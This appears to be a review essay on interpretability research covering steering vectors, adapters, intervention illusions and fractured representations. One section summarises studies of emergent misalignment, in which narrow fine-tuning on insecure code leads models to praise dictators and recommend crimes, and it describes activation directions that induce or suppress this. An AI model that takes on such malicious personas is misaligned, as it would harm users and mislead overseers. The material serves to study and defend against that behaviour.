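The pattern of gains fits Gröger and colleagues' view that adaptation mainly selects abilities the base model already has. The shift adapter raised accuracy from 51.1% to 98.5% on sorting encyclopedia articles by topic, but only from 50.8% to 54.3% on medical entrance exams, which need specific knowledge.

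A rule that the model could not have learned before is a stricter test. In one experiment, a table assigned an unrelated word to each letter of the alphabet, and the model had to answer with the word for the first letter of the input. The shared part of a LoRA kept 64% of the gain on this task, compared with 92% on tasks that the base model can already do, such as copying the input.

However, a shift adapter trained directly on such a table can learn it, so the result is not a clear exception. On larger tables, the adapter answered up to about 200 entries correctly. With 500 entries, it got only 115 right, while even a rank-1 LoRA got 95% right. A constant vector can therefore store new information, so its success on a task does not by itself prove that the model already had the ability.

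Performance on unseen cases distinguishes the two possibilities better. After training on eight entries of the letter table, a shift adapter answered 28% of the questions about those letters and 0.1% of the questions about other letters. For styles such as answering in French or as a pirate, eight examples gave 59% of the improvement that 80 examples gave, even though all the test instructions were new and eight examples are very unlikely to be enough to teach a model French.

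The researchers also tested whether the base model's activations predict what a shift adapter can learn. They trained a linear classifier to read the answers to six artificial rules from the activations of four unadapted models. Across the 24 combinations of rule and model, the classifier's accuracy and the shift adapter's correlated at 0.98. For example, the classifier could read the number of words in the input and the shift adapter could learn it, but neither worked for the remainder when the number of vowels is divided by three. On this vowel rule, shift adapters for two of the models scored 36% and 37%, where guessing would score 33%, while rank-64 LoRAs reached 52% and 55%, so LoRA can evidently add some computation that the model lacked.

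Checkpoints from the pretraining of OLMo-2-7B are consistent with this. After 9 billion tokens, LoRA could make the model answer in 40 to 42 of 42 non-Latin writing systems, but a shift adapter could do so in only 7 or 8. By 105 billion tokens, the model had learned enough from pretraining for the shift adapter's constant push to work in 38 to 41.

The claim about selection is therefore well supported for short answers, familiar styles and simple rules. These tests provide less evidence about long reasoning, where adaptation might have to change how one step leads to the next.

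### Vectors from paired prompts

Researchers usually calculate steering vectors from activations instead of training them. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) studies a common method, contrastive activation addition. The method uses questions with two possible answers, only one of which shows the behaviour being studied. For example, a question about the preference for immediate rewards might offer a choice between 10 dollars now and 100 dollars in a week.

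The model processes each question twice, once followed by each answer. If a⁺ and a⁻ are the activations at the answer token in the two runs, the steering vector is the average difference over N questions:

s = (1/N) · Σ (a⁺ − a⁻)

To steer the model, the experimenter replaces each activation h with h + λ·s, where λ sets the strength.

Braun tested 36 behaviours in Llama-2-7B-Chat, computing a steering vector for each from 250 questions and testing it on 500 others. The vector was added after layer 13 with λ = 1. Each question had two answers, and the effect was the change in the intended answer's logit minus the other's. The average effect was positive, but on about a third of the questions the vector made the intended answer less likely relative to the other. This share ranged from 3% to 50% across behaviours.

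Even a tiny reversal counts here, so some of the reversed questions may hardly have changed. Earlier work that Braun cites also attributes part of the unreliability to models' bias toward certain answer tokens, such as A over B, regardless of the question.

To explain the differences between behaviours, Braun measured directional agreement, the average cosine between the steering vector and the individual differences that went into it:

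agreement = (1/N) · Σ cos(a⁺ − a⁻, s)

Suppose two questions give the differences (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6). Their average is (0.8, 0), which has a cosine of 0.8 with each. If the differences are instead (0.1, 0.99) and (0.1, −0.99), their average is (0.1, 0), which has a cosine of only about 0.1 with each and so represents almost nothing of what distinguishes the answers to either question. If a third question gives the difference (−0.2, 0.98), adding this average moves its activation slightly away from the intended answer.

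Behaviours had larger average effects and fewer reversals when agreement was higher, and also when their positive and negative activations overlapped less along the steering direction. Both measures come from the data used to build the vector, so a researcher can calculate them before steering.

Raising the agreement does not necessarily make the vector more reliable. Braun also built vectors from prompts that began with an instruction or examples of the behaviour, which made the differences agree more. But none of the seven kinds of prompt worked clearly better than the others, and with each kind the vectors still reversed 29% to 43% of the answers. A likely reason is that putting the same instruction before every question adds much the same difference to every pair, which raises the cosine without adding information about the behaviour.

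Braun concludes that a single constant vector is too simple for behaviours whose representation is not close to a straight line. Gröger and colleagues' comparison suggests that the way researchers calculate the vector is also part of the problem. Across nine behaviours and 18 models, trained shift adapters scored 0.68 on average, while the best vectors calculated from activations scored 0.17, even when their strength was tuned. The two methods scored almost the same on bulleted lists (0.89 and 0.88), but very differently on repeating the last word of the input (0.85 and 0.01).

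The same gap appeared on 500 concepts from AxBench, a steering benchmark with scores from 0 to 2. On Gemma-2-2B, the shift adapter scored 0.87 and the best calculated vector scored 0.21. So in many cases an effective constant push exists, but averaging differences does not find it. The two studies used different behaviours, so some of the behaviours Braun tested may still have no good constant vector.

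### Adjusting the strength for each text

A well-chosen steering direction also needs a suitable strength. The vectors trained by Gröger and colleagues kept at least 90% of their effect when rescaled to between 0.80 and 1.34 times their original length, but lost half of it at 0.61 or 1.86 times. A fixed strength may therefore move some activations too far and others not far enough.

Finlayson and colleagues steered activations at layer 16 of Llama 3.1 8B from English into a Chinese basin. Their steering vector was the average activation on Chinese Wikipedia minus the average on English Wikipedia. From an English activation, they searched in the direction of this vector for the next basin and moved the activation to the point where a further small step would change the output least. They left the activation unchanged if the only other basin lay in the opposite direction, which often meant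 that the model was already producing Chinese.

They tested this on 10,000 tokens from English Wikipedia and 10,000 from other web pages. The table shows how often the model's most probable next token was Chinese and how often it was from another language. The remaining tokens, such as punctuation, could belong to either category.

| Steering strength | Wikipedia: non-Chinese | Wikipedia: Chinese | Web: non-Chinese | Web: Chinese |
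|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original vector | 17.2% | 59.2% | 18.7% | 58.6% |
| Best fixed strength | 11.2% | 68.1% | 8.2% | 74.8% |
| Chosen from the basins | 10.6% | 69.1% | 6.6% | 77.9% |
| Best possible for each activation | 4.4% | 79.1% | 3.9% | 82.4% |

On the web pages, choosing the strength from the basins gave 19% fewer non-Chinese tokens (1.6 percentage points) and 4% more Chinese tokens (3.1 points) than the best fixed strength. Most of the total improvement came from tuning the fixed strength, which the researchers did on 1,000 Wikipedia activations. The basin method needed no tuning, and its advantage was larger on the web pages than on Wikipedia.

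This partly addresses the unreliability that Braun found. It can correct a push that is too weak or too strong, but no positive strength can correct a vector that points the wrong way for a particular text. The languages also had clearly separate basins, which many of Braun's behaviours may lack. Even the best possible strength failed on some activations, mainly in the middle of an English word.

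### Emergent misalignment

A small trained change can also affect far more than its training data covers. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on programming tasks answered with insecure code. The resulting model gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect called emergent misalignment.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) summarises the original results. After researchers fine-tuned a model on 6,000 examples of insecure code, its answers included praise for dictators and recommendations to commit crimes. On eight questions the researchers had selected, 20% of the answers were misaligned, compared with 6% on a set of 48 questions fixed in advance. To count as misaligned, an answer had to score below 30 out of 100 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence, which excluded gibberish. The effect largely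 disappeared when the training prompts presented the same code as material for a security course, so the code alone could not explain it.

*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites experiments in which a very small change to the model, a single rank-1 LoRA, was enough to produce the effect. Such an update, like a ROME edit, can only push activations along one fixed direction, by an amount, A·z, that varies from text to text. The paper also describes three kinds of explanation for why the effect is so broad: the training strengthens a malicious character that the model can already imitate, the model infers an intention from the data, or the training process favours broad changes.

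### Searching for the direction responsible

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues (2026) used a sparse autoencoder to look for the malicious character. The autoencoder direction that best pushed the original model towards misalignment was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, and they call it the "toxic persona" feature. OpenAI's follow-up, *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, found that some other features become less active in misaligned models. Strengthening several of these made the models behave normally again, so more than one direction is involved, though suppressing them in the original model often did little to make it misaligned.

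Nadaf tested whether such directions exist before the harmful training. Nadaf gave Qwen2.5-14B the same responses after describing the speaker as either reckless or cautious. Because the responses were identical, any difference in the activations came from the description. For each of four subjects, including code and sports, Nadaf kept the four main directions of this difference. The sets for different subjects overlapped by 0.51 on a scale from 0 to 1, while random sets would overlap by less than 0.001.

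Removing these directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning lowered the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions made no difference. Adding them to the original model produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time, which is stronger evidence that such a direction existed before fine-tuning. The removal result is harder to interpret because removing the directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour in the training data, so there may have been nothing to generalise.

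Nadaf's own models also did not reproduce the result of Betley and colleagues' control. After training on insecure code, 1.8% to 5.2% of answers were misaligned, compared with 4.5% to 8.0% after training on the version for a security course. The effect of the stated purpose may depend on the model or the amount of training.

Earlier work had reported that models trained on different harmful datasets develop nearly the same misalignment direction, with cosines mostly above 0.8. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai et al., 2026) found that this holds only for similar datasets. In a 32-billion-weight Olmo model, the directions from bad medical advice and risky financial advice had a cosine of 0.77, but those from medical advice and insecure code had a cosine of −0.04. In the model trained on bad medical advice, removing the medical-advice direction lowered the rate of misaligned answers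 from 4.5% to 1.3%, while removing the insecure-code direction raised it to 15.3%.

### Predicting how far the effect spreads

Li and colleagues also asked whether one can predict which questions will get harmful answers before any harmful training takes place. They ran the original model on the training prompts and averaged the activations. For each of 822 test prompts, they then measured the distance from this average:

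distance = 1 − cos(activation on the test prompt, average activation on the training prompts)

Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, prompts closer to the training data got more harmful answers after fine-tuning, with an average rank correlation of −0.73, compared with −0.07 in the original models. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) likewise found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that activations from before fine-tuning could predict alignment scores afterwards.

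The figure of −0.73 probably overstates how well distance predicts the answer to a single prompt, because Li and colleagues averaged scores over groups of up to 20 prompts at similar distances and reported the layer that gave the best result. For three of the four datasets (all except insecure code), prompts that left more freedom in how to answer were also closer to the training data, which could explain part of the correlation.

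A rank-1 push has strength A·z, which suggests why distance might matter. Suppose training on bad medical advice makes A point along the average activation of the medical prompts. For activations of equal length, A·z is then proportional to the cosine between the new prompt's activation and that average. A prompt with a cosine of 0.9 gets three times as strong a push as one with a cosine of 0.3. To confine the harm to medicine, A would have to be orthogonal to everything that the activations of medical questions share with those of other questions. No one has tested this explanation directly, but Li and colleagues cite work by Soligo and colleagues that found broad misalignment easier to train than misalignment confined to one task.

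Li and colleagues argue that their result rules out the malicious character as an explanation, because distance did not consistently predict harmfulness when they instructed the original models to be evil. But fine-tuning could strengthen such a character more on some prompts than on others, which would also produce their result. Their evidence shows that the effect is uneven more clearly than it shows what causes it.

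The format of the training data matters as well as its content. Rewriting the same material as programming tasks instead of requests for advice reduced misalignment by about half. Adding one or a few random tokens to the end of a test question barely changed its meaning, but the average harmfulness of the answers varied by 52 to 74 points out of 100, depending on the tokens. Distance from the training data did not predict these differences. A direction that the researchers fitted to the harmfulness scores on the 822 prompts predicted them better, with correlations of 0.53 to 0.75.

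*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports similar sensitivity when researchers try to reverse the effect. Training on a few harmless examples seemed to realign a misaligned model almost immediately, mostly because the responses in the two training sets differed in length. After the researchers matched the lengths and kept the content the same, further training could repeatedly misalign and realign the models.

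## Whether surprising effects show that representations are not understood

Results like these lead some people to infer that nobody understands what language models have learned. Spelled out, the argument is:

1. Anyone who understands a representation can predict what altering it will do.
2. Researchers alter representations and keep getting effects they did not predict.
3. Therefore, researchers do not understand the representations.

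A Quanta Magazine article gives an informal version of the argument that surprising effects show a lack of understanding. In it, Asma Ghandeharioun of Google DeepMind says that many things about these networks seem certain, but "when you take a closer look, they just aren't". Martin Wattenberg of Harvard says in the same article that the field is well ahead of where it was five years ago. Both can be right, because the argument sets too high a standard for understanding and doesn't distinguish between kinds of surprise.

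### Understanding and prediction

A system can follow a simple, known law and still be unpredictable in detail. Take the rule

x_next = 4x · (1 − x)

for numbers between 0 and 1. Nothing about it is hidden, but a small error in x roughly doubles at each step, so an error of one part in ten billion grows to the size of x itself after about 33 steps. Language models have a similar problem when two tokens are almost tied and a rounding error decides between them.

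Someone who understands a system in which small errors grow can still predict how fast they grow and how long a forecast will stay reliable. A fairer premise would be that understanding lets a person predict some effects and say in advance where prediction will fail. On that premise, a surprising effect counts against an account of a representation only if the account implied that the effect could be reliably predicted.

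A failed prediction doesn't show what the researcher misunderstood. The effect of changing an activation also depends on every later layer. A researcher could be right about which direction represents French and still be wrong about the output, because a later layer compensates for the change or because the change stays within an activation plateau, a region where the output barely varies.

People can predict events without understanding them. Babylonian astronomers forecast eclipses from the intervals between past eclipses in their records, without a correct account of how the moon and the earth move. Successful predictions are therefore good evidence of understanding only when people could not have made them just by extending a known pattern.

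### Predictions made in advance

Alterations keep surprising researchers, but researchers rarely write up a perturbation that did what everyone expected, so the published record is a poor guide to how often predictions fail. Several of the anomalies now have known mechanisms, though in most cases researchers found the mechanism after the surprise.

An explanation devised after a result is weaker evidence than a prediction, because researchers can fit the explanation to the result. Suppose that 20 mistaken accounts of a model each have an independent 5% chance of matching the outcome of an experiment. A researcher who commits to one of them beforehand will match the outcome 5% of the time, while one who sees the outcome first will find at least one account that fits 64% of the time (1 − 0.95²⁰). A later explanation can count as much as a prediction if researchers then use it to correctly predict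 something new.

| Finding | What researchers expected | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Removing one weight ruins a model | Little damage | They found an amplifier mechanism, which passed further tests |
| Models cannot repeat certain tokens | Nothing; they found the tokens by accident | They now use the weights to pick out suspect tokens before prompting the model |
| One ROME edit ruins a model | Little damage | They traced the collapse to mismatched keys and prevented it |
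| Edits work in layers where tracing does not find the fact | Edits work best where tracing finds it | The prediction failed |
| A noisy model's naming errors partly match those of people with aphasia | A match for some kinds of error but not for two based on sound | The prediction mostly held, in one model |
| A push along one feature direction has more effect than a push split between two | This result, from the theory of superposition | The prediction held, but the difference was small |

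By this standard, researchers understand glitch tokens best. Land and Bartolo's screening, which looks only at the weights, flagged most of the tokens that later failed. The amplifier mechanism also meets the standard well, because it correctly implied which input coordinate would trigger the spikes, although researchers worked it out only after they knew about them. The predictions researchers made from the start were about smaller effects, and none was about a collapse.

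Some methods produce explanations even for a network that has learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found regions that seemed to respond to emotion, because it ran many tests without correcting for their number. The paper finds similar results in a BERT model with random weights. Some of the model's activations correlated with whether a film review was positive, and a simple classifier could predict the sentiment from them with some accuracy. The paper recommends running every analysis on a randomised network as well, and reporting only what the trained network adds.

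Psychologists responded to false positives in their field by preregistering studies, which means publishing their predictions before collecting data. *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026) does this for number representations in six models. The results supported four hypotheses, including one that representations change more sharply where the number of digits changes. A prediction that temperatures would show a similar effect failed. Four other hypotheses could not be tested, mostly because the models made too few mistakes.

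*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) derives its predictions from the linear representation hypothesis, a general theory that models build their activations from a set of feature directions. If so, sparse autoencoders trained on different texts should find many of the same features. Tests on two models that turn text into vectors were encouraging. But *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) warns that evidence about one feature does not carry over to another. For example, some models represent the days of the week on a circle.

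### Interventions that succeed for the wrong reason

Many researchers regard intervention as the proper test of an interpretation. According to Grant and colleagues, even those who find features through correlations often use intervention as the final test. In an interchange intervention, the researcher runs a model on two texts and copies part of an activation from one run into the other. If that part represents the order of two names, the output should change as if the names had switched places. The researcher makes this prediction in advance and can check it on new texts.

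Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how the prediction can come true for the wrong reason. They construct a small network that turns an input x into three hidden values, (x, 0, x), and computes

y = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃

so its output always equals x. The output ignores h₁, and h₂ is always zero, so the signal travels through h₃. The inputs 1 and 5 give (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). If a researcher copies the component along the direction (1, 1, 0) from the second into the first, the hidden values become (3, 2, 1) and the output is 2·2 + 1 = 5. The network behaves as if its input had been 5, although h₃ has not changed. The difference between the inputs came from h₁, which has no effect on the output, and reached the output through h₂, which is normally inactive.

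Something similar happened in GPT-2 small. When an unfinished sentence says that Mary and John visit a store and John hands over some milk, the model names Mary as the recipient. The researchers used an optimiser to search one feed-forward block's intermediate activations for a direction representing the order of the names. Copying the component along this direction reduced the correct name's lead, measured in logits, by 46.7%. However, the block's down-projection turns 3,072 numbers into 768, so it ignores at least three quarters of the dimensions of its input. When the researchers removed the ignored part of the direction, the reduction fell to 13.5%. When they copied the block's entire activation, the correct name's lead grew slightly.

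A direction that the optimiser found in the residual stream passed the same test. It reduced the lead by 140.7%, enough to make the model favour the wrong name on average. It still reduced the lead by 127.5% when the part that the most relevant attention heads ignore was removed.

The researchers argue that this effect explains why ROME can edit a fact in a layer that does not store it. In layers 20 to 35 of GPT2-XL, they closely approximated ROME's edits by intervening along a single direction. The intervention almost completely stopped working when they removed the part of the direction that the down-projection ignores.

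Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion" and consider such directions real facts about how networks represent information. They apply the removal test to h₃, which everyone agrees is the right answer in the small network. It fails, since the output rises from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5. But it fails because they leave the remaining part of the direction shorter than length 1. With the length restored, as the usual formula requires, the output is 5. The misleading direction (1, 1, 0) also gives 5 when the length is restored, so the small network cannot settle the dispute.

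Their objection to the GPT-2 experiment is stronger. The intervention changed which name the model preferred only 4.2% of the time, which they regard as a null result. In their own work on a larger model, interventions produced the predicted answer about 85% of the time. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components share the signal, so an intervention that removes almost half of the preferred name's lead matters even if it rarely changes the answer.

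Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, investigated the dispute by planting hidden pathways in four models with up to seven billion weights. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, so the researchers could switch them off to see which interventions had depended on them. In one task, they used an optimiser to search for a direction that controlled whether the model wrote "he" or "she". When the pathways worked by pushing individual neurons outside their normal range, they accounted for most of the effect in 81% to 100% of successful interventions. For singular and plural verbs, the share ranged from 0.2% in GPT-2 to 76% in Qwen2.5-7B.

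Measuring how far an intervention moved the activation did not reveal the problem. In the pronoun task, interventions that succeeded through a planted pathway tended to stay closer to natural activations than those that succeeded through the model's own mechanism. So keeping this distance small, which Grant and colleagues proposed as a first remedy, is not enough.

In the unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions depended on neurons outside their normal range. But when the researchers barred a search from using the most obvious directions, about 30% of its successes on verbs in Qwen2.5-7B depended on such neurons. Checking for out-of-range neurons caught 80% to 94% of the interventions that succeeded through planted pathways that used them, but at most 2.6% when the pathway kept every neuron within its normal range and only the combination was unusual. Illusions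 that depend on out-of-range neurons therefore seem to be uncommon in ordinary experiments, but nobody knows how common illusions that depend on unusual combinations are.

### Tangled representations behind good output

All these tests depend on the assumption that there is an orderly representation to find. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) doubt that good output guarantees one. They compared two small networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Each network takes a pixel's position and returns its colour, so a single image shows everything the network does.

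The first network came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by repeatedly choosing their favourites from 15 variants. The researchers took a second network of the same design and trained it from random weights by gradient descent until its picture looked identical to the first network's.

They then changed one weight at a time through a range of values and redrew the picture at each step. In the bred network, one weight controlled the height of the mouth and another made the skull wink. Most changes kept the skull symmetrical. In the trained network, changing any weight produced meaningless distortions. The published figures show selected examples, but the researchers also released the full set.

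Two formulas for the absolute value of x show how identical outputs can respond so differently:

w·|x|

w₁·max(x, 0) + w₂·max(−x, 0)

The formulas always give the same outputs if every weight is 1. Raising w to 1.2 makes both sides of the graph steeper, but raising w₁ to 1.2 changes only the right side. In the bred network, symmetry appears early and later layers build on it, while the trained network produces the two sides separately until its last layer. Kumar and colleagues call a representation fractured if it splits one concept into disconnected pieces, and entangled if things that should be independent affect one another. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) makes the general point that two representations can match on every observed output and still respond differently to an intervention.

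The trained network might be orderly in some other set of coordinates, which changing single weights would hide, so Kumar and colleagues also moved many weights at once in random directions. The bred network's skull image still changed in meaningful ways, while the trained network's did not.

The evidence about language models is much weaker. GPT-3 correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers in three out of three attempts, but always got the total wrong for chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 could do both. Kumar and colleagues point out that better answers do not prove that the fracture has gone, since the trained skull also looks perfect. They are right, but this makes the hypothesis very hard to test from a model's answers. They also accept that more data might unify a representation. Training a network on a single picture does little to make it represent symmetry as a general rule.

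The effects of changing single weights in language models don't look much like those in the network trained to draw the skull. Changing any weight in that network distorted the skull, while removing 7,000 of Llama-7B's largest weights did little harm. This doesn't refute the hypothesis that language models have fractured representations, because fractured pieces would often duplicate one another and could make a model more tolerant of damage. *Are UFOs Real?* (2026), a follow-up that tries to encourage more regular representations during training, describes the mechanistic understanding of fracture as still undeveloped.

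If language models do have fractured representations, researchers will keep finding surprising effects however much their methods improve. A researcher could correctly understand that a representation is a patchwork and still have no short description they could use to predict the effect of each weight.

### Predicting failures without explaining them

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes the more practical view that an explanation is a simplified model, which researchers should judge by how well it helps them predict and control a system. In *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) provide some of the best evidence that such prediction is possible. They change prompts but not weights, and try to predict which rewordings of a question will turn a correct answer into a wrong one.

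The researchers used 500 multiple-choice questions, each reworded in six ways, such as by adding irrelevant information. Qwen3-32B answered 399 of the original questions correctly, and 193 of the 2,394 rewordings of these made it fail. To predict the failures, Hu and colleagues combined three measurements in a standard statistical formula, logistic regression:

M = the correct answer's logit minus the highest logit of a wrong answer, on the original question

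D = the distance between the residual streams for the original and the reworded question, at the last token and at a chosen layer

G = the same distance at a later layer, divided by D

The risk of failure was higher when M was small and when D and G were large. The formula ranked a harmful rewording above a harmless one with probability 0.953 for Qwen and 0.910 for Gemma 4 31B, compared with 0.869 and 0.787 for M alone. None of the questions or kinds of rewording in this test had been used to fit the formula.

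The scores are somewhat optimistic because the researchers chose the layers using the same dataset. On a second dataset, Qwen's score was 0.926, lower than the 0.956 for M alone, and the formula predicted failure in 10% of cases when only 2.5% failed. This comparison is imprecise because there were only 15 failures. The results were better on 241 new questions, where Hu and colleagues used the formula to look for risky rewordings without seeing the model's answers to them. Those they selected failed 20% of the time, compared with 2.5% for rewordings rated as low-risk.

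The prediction also comes late, because the researchers had to run the reworded question through 54 of Qwen's 64 layers to calculate G, and they needed to know the correct answer to calculate M.

Hu and colleagues warn that their formula is not a mechanism. For 44 questions, they took one rewording that caused an error and one that did not, and compared how each shifted the residual stream. They then gave the harmful shift part of the harmless shift's direction, keeping M, D and G the same. This removed 33 of the 44 errors (75%), compared with about 39% for random changes of direction. The reverse exchange caused errors in 34% of harmless cases, compared with about 1% for random changes. The direction of the shift therefore affects the answer, but the formula does not include it.

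An equivalent test on weights would require researchers to predict the effect of a change from measurements on the intact model alone. They would need to fix their formula before seeing any results, then try it on models and kinds of change they had not used to develop it, including zeroed weights, noise and edits. The formula should also beat simple baselines, such as the size of the weight or the model's margin on each question, and predict how bad the damage will be.

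Single weights pose an extra difficulty because critical ones are so rare. If one of a model's seven billion weights is critical, a rule that wrongly flags only 0.1% of the others still produces seven million false alarms. The rule could score above 0.99 and still be almost useless for finding the critical weight. The search for activation spikes comes closest to what is needed because it picks out a few candidates before anyone removes them. However, Wesel's results show that removing the candidates does not always ruin the model.
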